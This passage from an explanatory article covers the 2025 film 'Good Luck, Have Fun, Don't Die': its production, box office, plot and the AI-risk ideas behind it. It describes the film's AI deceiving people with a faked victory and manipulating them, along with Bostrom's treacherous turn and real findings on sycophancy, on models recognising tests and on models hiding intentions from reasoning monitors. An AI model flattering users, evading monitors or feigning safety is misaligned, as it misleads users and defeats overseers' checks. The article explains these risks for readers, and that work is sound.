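# "Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die": Gore Verbinski's 2025 film about a rogue AI

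## How the film was made and released

*Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* is a 2025 science-fiction comedy about a man who walks into a Los Angeles diner one night, says he comes from the future and tells the customers that a rogue artificial intelligence is about to wreck the world. He wants a handful of them to leave with him at once and help him stop it a few blocks away. This is his 117th attempt. Whenever the mission fails, he restarts the night and tries a different combination of people.

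Gore Verbinski, who made the first three *Pirates of the Caribbean* films, directed the film. Matthew Robinson, co-writer of the 2020 film *Love and Monsters*, wrote the screenplay. Sam Rockwell, an Oscar winner for *Three Billboards Outside Ebbing, Missouri*, plays the traveller, known only as the Man From the Future. Haley Lu Richardson plays Ingrid, a party entertainer who is allergic to electronics. Juno Temple plays Susan, whose son died in a school shooting. Michael Peña and Zazie Beetz play Mark and Janet, a couple who teach at a high school, and Asim Chaudhry plays Scott, an Uber driver.

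The Man From the Future fears an artificial superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who expect such a system often also expect a singularity, the supposed point after which AI improves itself faster than people can follow or control. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend. Engagement optimisation means tuning a system, such as a social media feed, to maximise the time and attention people give it. Verbinski came to think of the film's superintelligence as a product of engagement optimisation, though the script did not start with that idea.

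### The script

The idea for the film started with diners. Robinson grew up in Los Angeles near a branch of Norms, the chain where the story opens, and in Script Magazine's *Rage, Rockwell, and Why Subtlety Was Never the Point* he recalled that customers had gone from reading the paper or talking to looking at their phones. At the time he had several small, angry story ideas about technology. He had written one, the story of Mark and Janet, as a television comedy pilot titled "Don't Trust Anyone Under 30". The pilot centred on a literature major trying to connect with other students over books, but Robinson decided it did not have enough material for a series.

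He consciously modelled the film on Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* rather than making it an anthology, so one journey frames the travellers' own stories. He found that the film had room for three such stories besides the journey. Each had to link technology addiction with numbness to violence, especially violence against children, and he cut ideas that dealt with only one of the two.

Robinson says he wrote the Man From the Future's opening speech in one sitting before lunch, with Rockwell already in mind, along with the insult comedian Don Rickles and a good deal of Falstaff. He says the filmed version matches what he wrote that day. In Daily Dead's *Director Gore Verbinski Embraces the Absurdity of Life*, Verbinski called the monologue, which runs for eleven minutes on screen, "almost unchanged". Robinson spent years working out the proportions of the rest of the script because each backstory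 altered the pace of the whole. He worked through drafts in development sessions at 3 Arts Entertainment, a Beverly Hills company that would co-produce the film. The copy Verbinski later received was dated 2017.

Robinson told Script Magazine that studios said many times they would buy the script if he took out the school shooting in Susan's story. He refused. He said he would like to claim moral conviction, but he could not see what the film was without the shooting. That is easy to believe, given his test for what belonged in the script. Without the shooting, the film would lose most of the link between phones and violence, which was his reason for putting these particular stories together.

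Verbinski came to the project in 2020, when his standing with the studios was low. He had won an Oscar for the animated western *Rango* in 2012, and his second and third *Pirates* films had each taken around a billion dollars. Then *The Lone Ranger* (2013) earned $260 million on a budget of $250 million, a large loss after marketing and the cinemas' share of ticket sales, and *A Cure for Wellness* (2016) also failed. The Ringer's *What's a Big-Budget Filmmaker Without the Budget?* (2026) says he then spent time in "director jail", meaning that studios no longer trusted him with their money. Verbinski says he worked every day of those years. Much of that work went into *Cattywampus*, an animated musical that Netflix dropped in 2022 after spending nearly $100 million on it.

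The producer Erwin Stoff sent Verbinski Robinson's script while the two men were developing a miniseries from Alfred Bester's novel *The Stars My Destination*. Stoff had tried other candidates first. In TheWrap's *'Everybody on the Movie Needs to Open a Vein'*, Verbinski says he felt within the week that they had to make the film immediately, and that he too thought of Rockwell as soon as he read the opening.

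The script took two more years of writing. Verbinski thought the first half was brilliant and changed little of it. In the second half, he and Robinson developed the Man From the Future's past, which the early drafts had barely sketched. Verbinski modeled the character on Al Pacino's bank robber in *Dog Day Afternoon*, whose goal is always clear to the audience. They also rethought the villain. Verbinski said AI had changed a great deal since 2017, and he now wanted an AI that needs people to like it rather than a killing machine like the one in *The Terminator*. In Filmmaker's *Trying to Make a Psychotic Opera*, he said Robinson's original draft already had a child in a bedroom who stood for the AI, and that they built outwards from the bedroom.

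If Verbinski's dates are right, most of this rewriting was done by about 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. That makes social media feeds a likelier source for the needy villain than chatbots, which fits his description of AI as something that learned about people by studying what keeps them on their devices. The producers saw real AI catching up with the story and pushed to get the film moving because they feared it would come out too late to matter.

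### The money and the shoot

"No studio was interested in making this movie, period," Verbinski told Filmmaker. Robinson, however, remembers studios that would have bought the script with one cut. The two may be describing different years, or Verbinski may mean the film as written, including the shooting. He explained that the film was not a sequel, belonged to no single genre and kept changing tone, so an executive could not easily say whom it was for. His explanation did not involve Susan's story. When TheWrap asked whether the film's hostility to AI had put off studios that were courting AI companies, he did not take up the suggestion and returned to the point about sequels.

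Denise Chamian, the casting director, who also became a producer, proposed that they act as though the film were already going ahead and put out a casting call, which normally comes after the financing. Executives who saw it called to ask which studio was behind the film. Rockwell had already said yes, and Richardson, Beetz, Peña and Temple joined him. With that cast, the producers persuaded Constantin Film, a Munich production company, to back the film, and it ended up paying the whole $20 million budget.

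The final budget of $20 million was far less than Verbinski had wanted, and less than a twelfth of what *The Lone Ranger* had cost. He said Constantin liked everything about the project but offered a quarter of the money he was asking for. He has not given the original figure. If the $20 million was that quarter, he had hoped for about $80 million, but this is only a guess because the plan kept shrinking during the negotiations. In The Village Voice's *In 'Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die,' Misfit Director Gore Verbinski*, he described cutting the budget, then the shooting days, then the complexity.

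Verbinski estimates that the production shut down three or four times while he looked for a place it could afford to shoot. California approved the film for its tax incentive, but shooting there still cost more than Constantin would pay. The producers tried Vancouver and for a while planned to shoot in the snow in Winnipeg. They settled on South Africa, although the story takes place around La Cienega Boulevard in Los Angeles, and Verbinski still sounds slightly annoyed about it.

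The cast became public in February 2024, and Gizmodo relayed the news and the plan to shoot in Cape Town. Filming began there in April. On May 6, the film blogger Ruimy (2024) reported in *Gore Verbinski's 'Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die' Starts Shooting* that production was under way and declared Verbinski officially out of directors' jail.

Apart from his editor, Craig Wood, Verbinski had never worked with any of the crew. On arrival, he and the cinematographer, James Whitaker, took their two camera operators to dinner to talk about composition. The monologue worried him most. He first recorded the speech himself as a kind of radio play, then replaced his recording with one of Rockwell. He divided it into five chapters and worked out where everyone would stand and move. The crew then built the inside of Norms on stages in Cape Town to fit the movements he had planned.

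The production also saved money on visual effects. Verbinski had made several films with Industrial Light & Magic, one of the biggest effects companies, but this time he went to a small one, Ghost. He told its chief executive that the job would bring no profit, only good material for the company's showreel. "Nobody's getting paid," he told TheWrap, presumably meaning that nobody was being paid properly.

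### Festivals, cinemas and home release

Test audiences saw the film in August 2025. In early September, Briarcliff Entertainment, a small American distributor, bought the US rights from Constantin. TheWrap's *Gore Verbinski's 'Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die' Sets January 2026 Release* gave the theatrical release date as January 30, 2026.

The film was first shown publicly on September 24, 2025, as a "Secret Screening" at Fantastic Fest, a genre festival in Austin, Texas. The date comes from Ruimy's *Gore Verbinski's 'Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die!' Surprise Screens* (2025), published on September 25, which placed the screening on the previous night. According to Celluloid Junkie's *Cult Classics and Community* (2025), it was one of four secret screenings at the festival that year, along with Paul Thomas Anderson's *One Battle After Another* and Yorgos Lanthimos's *Bugonia*. Beyond Fest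 showed the film at the Egyptian Theatre in Los Angeles on September 28, and American Cinematheque's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2025) lists a question-and-answer session with Verbinski that evening. Some accounts confuse the two events, wrongly dating the Austin premiere to September 28 and placing the Q&A there.

Briarcliff then moved the US release back two weeks, to February 13, 2026. On the same day, Verbinski and Rockwell presented the film on stage at Berlin's international film festival (Berlinale, *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, 2026). The organisers' announcement listed it as a European premiere among the galas of Berlinale Special, a section outside the competition (Berlinale, 2026). Screen Daily also placed it in that section, though some sources say it played in the competition.

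That billing also casts doubt on the January 28 Belgian opening listed in The Numbers' *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die (2026)*, a box-office database entry from before the release. The entry's other foreign dates are more plausible: March 5 in Mexico; March 12 in Germany, with Constantin distributing the film itself; and April 9 in Brazil. All of these were planned dates, which distributors sometimes change.

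The American release ran 134 minutes and was rated R, mostly for language and violence. It opened seventh. Fortune (2026) reported that it took an estimated $3.6 million from 1,610 locations in its first three days, or roughly $2,200 at each, on a weekend when *Wuthering Heights* took $34.8 million. This was a modest but not hopeless start for a small distributor with an odd film, and some cinemas evidently kept showing it. In late February Briarcliff announced that it was postponing the digital release because of continued support in cinemas. "Movies deserve to be seen on the big screen, especially this one," the company wrote in a post that ComingSoon quoted in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die Digital Release Delayed for Best Reason*. The film had by then grossed about $7 million worldwide.

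Universal Pictures Home Entertainment's *Academy Award Winner Sam Rockwell Stars* (2026) set the digital release for March 10, so the film played only in cinemas for 25 days. American discs followed on April 21, and Entertainment in Video scheduled the British discs for June 1, according to *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die 4K Blu-ray* (2026). The film was on Hulu by June 19, when Mathai (2026), in *Sam Rockwell's 2026 Time Travel Sci-Fi Thriller Is A Must-Watch On Hulu*, urged people who had missed it in cinemas to watch it. It was still there on November 2, when Staniforth (2026), in *Sam Rockwell's Quirky Sci-Fi Time Travel Movie On Hulu*, also urged people to see the film, which critics had liked but too few people had paid to see.

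The film's final worldwide gross was about $9.7 million, just under half its budget. It failed as a cinema release, and the shortfall was larger than the difference between those figures because cinemas commonly keep around half of ticket sales. The distributors received perhaps $5 million and still had to pay for advertising.

Box-office figures alone don't show who lost money on the film, or how much. Constantin paid for it but had income beyond ticket sales, because it sold the rights to other companies. Briarcliff's fee was income for Constantin regardless of US ticket sales, so Briarcliff carried the risk of a poor turnout. Digital sales, discs and the Hulu deal brought in more money, which the $9.7 million excludes. A profit looks unlikely on these numbers, but working it out would require the price of the US rights, the terms of the Hulu licence and the home sales figures.

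## The story and the rules of its AI

At 10:10 one night, the Man From the Future walks into Norms, bearded and wearing a clear plastic raincoat, with wires around his head. Few customers look up from their phones when he starts to speak. He gets their attention by showing them what looks like a bomb on his chest, and keeps it by reciting their names and secrets, which he knows because he has already lived through this evening 116 times.

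The Man's speech explains what went wrong. Coyle quotes one line of it in *Sam Rockwell Amusingly Battles an AI Apocalypse*: "It all started with morning phone time." People gradually stopped taking part in their own lives, most withdrew into virtual reality, natural resources ran out and vast numbers died. LaineyGossip's *Sam Rockwell in Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* puts the toll at half of humanity. The Man believes that the right combination of customers can prevent all this, but he doesn't know which it is. When an attempt fails, he presses a button on his suit and returns to the front door of Norms. According to Ng (2026), in Film Threat's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, most attempts have ended before he got anyone out of the building.

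Susan and Ingrid are the only volunteers, and he turns Ingrid down at first. He forces five others to come: Mark and Janet, Scott, a Boy Scout leader named Bob and a woman named Marie. Amazing Stories' *Movie Review* (2026) gives six recruits, but Zumpe's *Movie review* names all seven. The Amazing Stories review also gives 177 attempts, while the other reviews that include a number give 117.

By now the police have surrounded the diner. The Man talks Bob into acting as a decoy, and the police shoot Bob dead. Susan then tells the group about a hidden way out through the office. The Man is astonished, because he has never heard of it in 116 attempts.

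### The three backstories

The film repeatedly cuts away from the escape to show how some of the recruits came to be in the diner. Mark is a substitute teacher at the school where Janet works. His pupils sit in silence, scrolling through short videos that begin as harmless nonsense and turn grotesque. When Mark touches a pupil's phone, the class turns on him, and a crowd of blank-faced teenagers hunts the couple through the school. A glowing image on their screens seems to control the teenagers. Mark and Janet escape using a colleague's homemade jammer, a toy gun rebuilt to disable electronics.

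This story shows that the phones can control people's bodies as well as hold their attention. It also introduces the teenagers who attack later and the weapon used against them.

Susan's story begins just after a gunman has killed her son, Darren, at his school. Shootings have become so common that the other bereaved mothers are calm and ask whether this is her first. They give her the card of a company that, with government support, clones dead children. The Shelidon blog's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die — and Other Things We Say Instead of Grieving* describes a couple Susan meets at a party, who are on their fourth clone of the same daughter and cheerfully discuss the changes they ordered this time, including her height. Susan can't afford the best version. Her new Darren breaks off mid-conversation to advertise nearby products, and like all the clones he says "Thank you for your service".

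The clone upsets her, and she is then introduced to an AI that has no body but imitates her son Darren and sounds much more like him than the clone does. Films and news reports sometimes call such a program a deadbot. The AI tells her to follow the man in the diner.

The deadbot appears to be helping Susan, but its advice may come from the AI, which later scenes show can work through all sorts of devices. The AI's involvement might also explain how Susan knew about the hidden exit. The plot doesn't require this reading, which would mean that the AI wanted the Man to reach the house. Either way, Susan's story introduces human cloning, which the ending depends on, and shows a grieving person who will take instructions from a good enough copy.

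Ingrid's nose bleeds when she is near phones or Wi-Fi. She dresses as a princess for children's parties, which suited her until the children started bringing phones. Her boyfriend, Tim, shared her life without technology. Then he tried a virtual reality headset, decided that the virtual world was better than the real one and left to live there permanently. His departure shows what the AI offers people and how readily a happy person might accept it, although Ingrid is the one character who can't do so without pain.

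### The house

Outside the diner, the Man tells the group that a nine-year-old boy is building the AI that will set off the singularity. Their mission is to install safety protocols from the future, which the Man carries on a USB drive, before the AI becomes sentient. The bomb on his chest is really his time machine, and a countdown shows how long they have. The boy's house is five blocks from Norms, according to *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die Ending Explained and Dissected* (2026).

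Two masked gunmen come after them. One shoots and kills Marie before dying himself. The rest of the group shelters in an empty house near the boy's, where the Man warns that something always attacks at this stage, and that it is different each time. He has faced trained mercenaries and a million rats. His companions guess that tonight's attacker will be kittens, a centaur or a single pug.

While they wait, he describes his childhood. His mother raised him in a bunker, hidden from the machines, in a world without sunlight. He left hoping to see a sunrise, and an AI drone found the bunker and killed her. Accounts differ on whether the drone followed him or detected a virtual reality headset he had switched on.

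The attackers turn out to be hundreds of phone-controlled teenagers. Mark and Janet hold them off with the jammers so the others can run. Then a giant centaur made of kittens appears and the teenagers flee. (Bui, in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die's Cliffhanger Ending Was Intentional*, describes it as a giant cat made of puppies.) The surviving gunman catches up with the group and admits that an anonymous client hired him to kill them. The Man talks him out of it, but Scott immediately runs the gunman over in a stolen car.

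A pleasant couple invite them into the boy's home. The father kills Scott with a cooking thermometer, and the Man shoots the father. The mother then confesses that she isn't the boy's mother and that someone paid her to play the part.

Behind the walls, a spiral staircase leads down to a concrete room where the boy sits typing on a heap of cables and discarded electronics. Susan recognises him as a clone. Ingrid can't bear the Wi-Fi and stays back while Susan and the Man go in with the drive. Robotic toys seize them both and stab the Man in the chest. With the countdown almost at zero, Ingrid comes in, bleeding from the nose, and pushes through flying cables towards the port.

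The AI pulls Ingrid into a virtual reality and speaks to her through the boy. It tells her that its arrival is inevitable, that she is pregnant, and that the child will grow up to be the Man From the Future. It says she can spare him his miserable life by choosing a better world, as Tim did. It presents all this as a way of sparing people pain. Ingrid answers, "You are us." When she plugs in the drive, the AI reboots.

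### The false victory

When the sun comes up, Mark and Janet are alive and the teenagers are themselves again. While everyone celebrates, the Man lies wounded with Ingrid beside him and begins to feel that something is wrong. He apologises to her, sets off his device and vanishes.

Just after he has gone, Ingrid works out that the AI has put the survivors in a simulated happy ending to keep them docile. Bui identifies two clues, Tim's return and the giant cat. Cinema Television Music's *Verbinski* adds a third, that every problem is settled at once, which rarely happens in real life. Ingrid tries to warn the others as an ambulance takes her away, and she sees the boy standing with a pug. He wishes her good luck and tells her to have fun and not die.

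The pug, the kittens and the centaur were all jokes the group made in the empty house. The AI seems to have been building things out of their conversation, so they may have been inside its simulation well before Ingrid reached the port. When Bui asked Verbinski about this, he wouldn't give a definite answer.

The Man is Ingrid's son. The AI tells her so, but it is an unreliable source because it is trying to stop her and then deceives her completely. However, the film also shows Ingrid's future, in which she goes off the grid because of her allergy and raises her child in the bunker where the drone will kill her.

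Back at Norms, it is 10:10 again. The Man goes straight to Ingrid, who has never met him, and eats some of her fries. He tells her that they went about it the wrong way and that he now wants to use rats to give everyone her allergy. She is baffled, then starts to smile, and he begins his 118th speech.

### What the AI can and cannot do

The film's AI follows fairly consistent rules, although the characters state only some of them aloud:

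1. Superintelligence arrives in every timeline. The Man tells the diner so, and the AI later says the same to Ingrid.
2. Nobody can prevent it, but people may be able to constrain it. This is why the Man brings code to the boy's room instead of simply trying to kill him.
3. The constraint has to go in before the AI becomes sentient. Nobody will write the safety protocols for another half century, so only a time traveller can deliver them in time.
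4. The AI already acts on the present. It works through hired gunmen and hired parents, through phones, toys and cables, and through monsters it has apparently invented.
5. It would rather give people a satisfying unreality than fight them. It does kill, but its offer to Ingrid and the false sunrise are both attempts to make people stop resisting of their own accord.

The deadline is hard to reconcile with what the AI is already doing, because a system that can hire killers and run a mob of teenagers sounds sentient before anyone has installed anything. In Bui's reading, the AI is already sentient and is using the cloned boy to upgrade itself. If so, the boy is working for the AI, and the Man has misunderstood the situation on all 117 nights. The protocols would then have arrived too late even if Ingrid had reached the port in the first minute.

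Another possible explanation is that Ingrid never leaves the virtual world the AI takes her into just before she plugs in the drive. The drive and the port would then be as unreal as the sunrise. The film leaves both possibilities open, and in either case the Man can't tell by looking whether the code went in.

### The odds of finding the right team

Trying out teams is hopeless even without a deceptive AI. Slant Magazine's *'Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die' Review* counts 47 people in the diner. The number of different groups of seven among them is 47! / (7! × 40!), or 62,891,499, where 47! means 47 × 46 × 45 and so on down to 1. This figure is calculated from the review's headcount and the seven recruits, and the Man does not give it.

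If every attempt used a different team of seven, 117 attempts would cover about one in every 537,500 possible teams. According to Inverse's *Beyond Fest 2025 Review*, he has about an hour each night. At one hour per attempt, trying every team would take more than 7,000 years.

The crowd size of 47 is less certain than the team size of seven. Amazing Stories puts the crowd at "30-some", but even 35 people could form about 6.7 million different teams, which is still far too many. Even if he knew that Ingrid had to be on the team, he would have to choose the other six from 46 people, which can be done in 9,366,819 ways.

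The calculation wrongly assumes that each failure rules out a team. The attack near the boy's house changes every time, so a team that lost to mercenaries might have succeeded against a different threat. When an attempt ended inside the diner, he learned almost nothing about how that team would have coped at the house.

He remembers each night, so he can use Susan's hidden exit on every later one, whoever comes with him. That probably helps him more than trying another hundred teams would. He also now knows that the AI can fake a victory, a problem that no choice of team would fix.

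### Why the next plan is an allergy

The code has to work inside a machine that can control what the people installing it see. The allergy works on people, so the AI could not block it. If phones and headsets made everyone ill, few people would spend their mornings scrolling and nobody would follow Tim into virtual reality. The plan is also based on the assumption that superintelligence will arrive whatever the Man does, and is meant to leave the AI without an audience.

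Ingrid has already shown that this can work, at least for one person. Her allergy kept her out of the virtual world that took her boyfriend, and she refused when the AI offered her a place in it. The allergy didn't make her immune to deception, since the false sunrise fooled her for a while, but it did make her unlikely to accept what the AI offers. The Man is betting that this would be enough to stop the AI if all eight billion people had the allergy.

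Allergies aren't infectious, and rats can't spread them. A more serious problem is that the AI can hire gunmen and fly drones to kill people who don't use phones. During the Man's childhood, a drone killed his mother even though she had the allergy and lived off the grid in a bunker.

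## What the writer and the director say the danger is

The film's AI kills people but also works hard to please them. The writer, Matthew Robinson, began with the fear that people will lose control of an AI smarter than they are, while the director, Gore Verbinski, fears they will give in to a machine designed to keep them hooked.

### Robinson's oncoming train

Robinson finished the script after reading *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) by philosopher Nick Bostrom. In SLUG Magazine's *Matthew Robinson on Writing Good Luck, Have Fun, Don’t Die*, he described the book as a warning about "the oncoming train of AI" and said it was "so terrifying that it was a comedy", and that he could not take it in as reality. As years passed and the film remained unmade, he worried that it would end up like somebody screaming about a train that had already hit them.

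Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could be ruinous even if nobody gave it a cruel goal. Intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, and nearly every aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody around to switch the system off. In Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview about the book, he gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people because they could turn it off and because it could make paperclips from their atoms. He thought most possible goals would end in much the same way, and that nobody yet knew how to give a machine a good one.

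Several scenes fit this account. Bostrom says a superintelligence that can't affect the physical world directly might manipulate people into acting for it, and the film's AI hires gunmen and a pair of fake parents. The Man's mission also depends on an idea close to Bostrom's, that people must install controls before the machine is strong enough to resist them.

Robinson's other worry is about American society and has little to do with superintelligence. He told Script Magazine that he began writing out of anger, fear and confusion at how fast things seemed to be getting worse in America. He linked phone addiction to numbness about violence against children, with the thought that children are also "on the front lines" of the addiction. The film's calm, practised mothers of murdered children come from this idea. Asked what he hoped audiences would take away, he talked about loving original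 science fiction and seeing films in cinemas, and did not mention AI.

Robinson offers no evidence that phones make people numb, and the film doesn't really either. Phones are a poor explanation for school shootings themselves, because teenagers in Europe and Japan have the same phones and school shootings there are rare. Robinson's claim about how people react to the shootings is harder to test, but Americans may have grown used to them simply because there have been so many.

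### Verbinski's needy machine

Verbinski says the 2017 draft had "some AI antagonists in it" but nothing like the final villain (SlashFilm, *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die Director Gore Verbinski Explains Why His*, 2026). He thought an AI that demands to be liked would be much worse than a killing machine such as HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

In his fullest explanation, given to Filmmaker, he said that companies have made AI study what keeps people on their devices, which means learning what they buy, how they think and, more importantly, what they hate. He expects such a system to have "our worst attributes ingrained in its source code". He also wondered whether people are narcissists because a God who needed worship made them in his own image, in which case AI would get its neediness from people in the same way.

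He also thinks of AI as a child whom people are mistreating. He complained to Bui, in *Gore Verbinski's Apocalyptic Warning Against AI*, that everyone discusses what AI is doing to us but not what we are doing to it in its "formative years". He likened the companies' constant adjustments of AI to foot-binding and predicted that it would have "mommy issues".

Researchers in a small field do study the question he says nobody asks. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some AI systems might soon have interests that matter morally. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on the subject in 2025.

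Verbinski's third complaint is about art. He asked Bui why AI is going after stories, songs and poems when it could be curing cancer. "You don't need to breathe for me," he said. He told The Austin Chronicle that the production used no AI and that he likes flaws, such as an awkward moment that an actor cannot repeat. At the Berlin festival he said he didn't want AI to "get in front of the creative process" (Giardina, 2026, *AI at Berlinale*). The complaint is fair as a statement of what he values, but AI companies also work on science. Two Google DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins.

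At other times he is much less gloomy. He told Filmmaker he was "cautiously optimistic", nervous but curious, and expected AI to help with some things. He joked that people might stop a future evil AI from killing everyone by telling it a little poem. He can see the appeal of an assistant like Radar, the clerk in *M\*A\*S\*H* who has things ready before anyone asks, but he worries that the assistant won't really belong to its user: "So is it serving you, or are you serving it?"

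Both men describe the comedy as a way to get people to swallow medicine. But Verbinski admitted in Berlin that some viewers "are just eating cake" (Malay Mail, 2026).

### Two dangers in one villain

The danger Robinson took from Bostrom is that people lose a contest with a machine that can achieve its goals without their consent. Verbinski's AI depends on that consent and succeeds when people stop wanting anything other than what it offers, so a world of contented users would meet its goal.

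The scenes that best support Verbinski's view are the ones without fighting. Tim tries on a headset and leaves Ingrid for a better world. The AI later offers Ingrid the same thing, and when she refuses, it gives the survivors a fake happy ending. Mark's pupils, who scroll in silence, are at an earlier stage of the same process. Verbinski told Filmmaker that Robinson came round to his view "a little bit", which seems about right for the finished film. A drone still kills the Man's mother and half of humanity still dies, which better suits the killing machine that Verbinski said he didn't want.

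The two dangers can overlap. In his book, Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine satisfying the wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate. One of his examples is a superintelligence that is told to make people happy and puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The film's false sunrise is a gentler version of this. A system built to please could also be an example of lost control if it were powerful enough and nobody could make it stop.

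### How real systems learn to please

Verbinski treats two kinds of AI as one, though companies build them differently. A social media feed usually predicts how likely a user is to watch, like, share or reply to each post. The company gives each action a weight, and the feed adds up the weighted predictions and shows the posts with the highest totals. If angry posts get more replies and replies carry a large weight, the feed will show more angry posts, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Verbinski's account of AI studying what we hate fits these systems well.

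Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This exposes a model to human cruelty and vanity, along with recipes, physics and apologies, but the training rewards accurate prediction regardless of whether anyone was engaged. Verbinski is wrong about this first stage when he says that developers designed language models around what keeps us engaged.

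He is closer to the truth about the second. Developers have people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and choose the better one. They use the choices to train another model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score well on those predictions. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot can learn to agree, whether or not it wants anyone's affection. This is called sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

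On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised users extravagantly and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

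Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such flattery is and how it affects people. They first gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models approved of what the user had done or planned 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

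The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers assigned some of them to a sycophantic chatbot and the rest to a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the rest did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply, and the effects were larger. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like, or telling people that it came from a human, made no significant difference to either result.

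People trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that people rated its quality about 9% higher. That small preference matters because companies use people's ratings to train the next model, and because repeat use is good for business.

This is decent evidence for a mild form of Verbinski's fear. The study measured what people said they intended to do shortly after one conversation, so it can't show whether they later apologised anyway, or what a year of flattery would do. The models it tested are now old. Nothing in it resembles an AI that demands affection or punishes people who withhold it, since a flattering chatbot gives in to its user instead of getting its own way as the film's AI does.

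The evidence also counts against his picture of the mistreated child. When he complained to Bui about executives interfering with AI, his example was their attempts to make it less sycophantic after reports that it had encouraged suicide. Companies make those attempts to avoid creating the villain in his film. If they left the systems alone, the systems would still have been trained to please.

### The false victory and the treacherous turn

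The film's ending is frightening because the Man nearly accepts a fake success as a real one. Bostrom described a related problem he called the treacherous turn. Suppose developers keep a new AI in a closed environment and plan to release it only if it behaves well for long enough. A clever enough AI with harmful goals will act exactly like a safe one to get released, and will keep doing so until it is too strong to stop. More testing of the same kind doesn't help, because safe and harmful AIs both pass.

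The film changes the order of events. Its AI has been sending killers all night and only pretends to be harmless after Ingrid plugs in the drive, so it hardly wins anyone's trust with a record of good behaviour, and it is already strong. In both cases, though, people judge a machine by evidence that the machine controls. The Man sees the sunrise he is looking for, just as a developer looking for polite answers would see those.

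Real testers have begun to face a weaker version of this difficulty. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, that the model sometimes recognised tests and remarked on it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a related problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They found that penalising a model whenever a monitor spots bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide those intentions and keep cheating. A model can recognise a test without having any secret plan. But good test results are weaker evidence if the model might behave differently when it doesn't detect a test, and developers can't find out whether it does just by running more tests that it recognises.

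### Why there is no port

The Man carries his safety protocols on a USB drive, and Ingrid only has to find the right socket. Real alignment work has no equivalent. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts a little at a time. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward the answers that raters or automatic graders prefer, and repeat. They don't write honesty as a block of code and attach it, and they can't simply open the finished model and check that honesty is there.

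Companies do add some safeguards separate from the model. A filter can block a dangerous request before it reaches the model, and a monitor can stop an agent mid-task. These are the closest thing to the film's drive, but they restrain the system from outside without changing its goals. Bostrom distinguishes controlling what an AI can do from shaping its goals. The film never explains which of these the protocols are supposed to do.

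The film's deadline is more realistic than the drive. The Austin Chronicle says many developers and ethicists believe the best time to put controls into AI has long passed. It names none of them, and OpenAI's withdrawal of a bad GPT-4o update within days suggests that this view is too pessimistic about present systems. OpenAI could withdraw the update because it ran the model on its own computers and the model did nothing to prevent it. Bostrom worries about a later system that anticipates correction and takes precautions against it. The important deadline is therefore when people lose the ability to change the system, rather than when it becomes sentient, as in the film. A machine could resist correction without feeling anything, and a sentient one might not resist.

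### Whether it has to happen

Verbinski told The Austin Chronicle, "It's coming," and said that at some point fear won't help and people will have to engage. The Man From the Future tells the diners much the same. Bostrom was no more hopeful in 2014, when he called the question of whether to stop building AI somewhat idle because too many people in too many fields had strong reasons to keep making small advances. He compared humanity to a school bus full of squabbling children, speeding down a mountain road with no driver.

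Verbinski is less fatalistic about the race between companies and countries. He asked whether the fact that somebody else will build something harmful justifies "that we should beat them to it", a question that only makes sense if those companies and countries have a choice.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. An American law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue unless their governments agreed to something similar.

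Susan's replacement son in the film is a clone, the product of a technology that people mostly decided not to pursue. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that they have made one. This is a precedent for restraint, but cloning a child brings little profit and no military advantage, and people expect plenty of both from AI. That makes a ban on superintelligence much harder to agree on and enforce, though not impossible.

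We can learn little from the Man's 117 attempts about whether a law passed ten years earlier would have helped, because every attempt begins at 10:10 on the same night, with the boy already at work a few blocks away.

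## What critics praised and what they faulted

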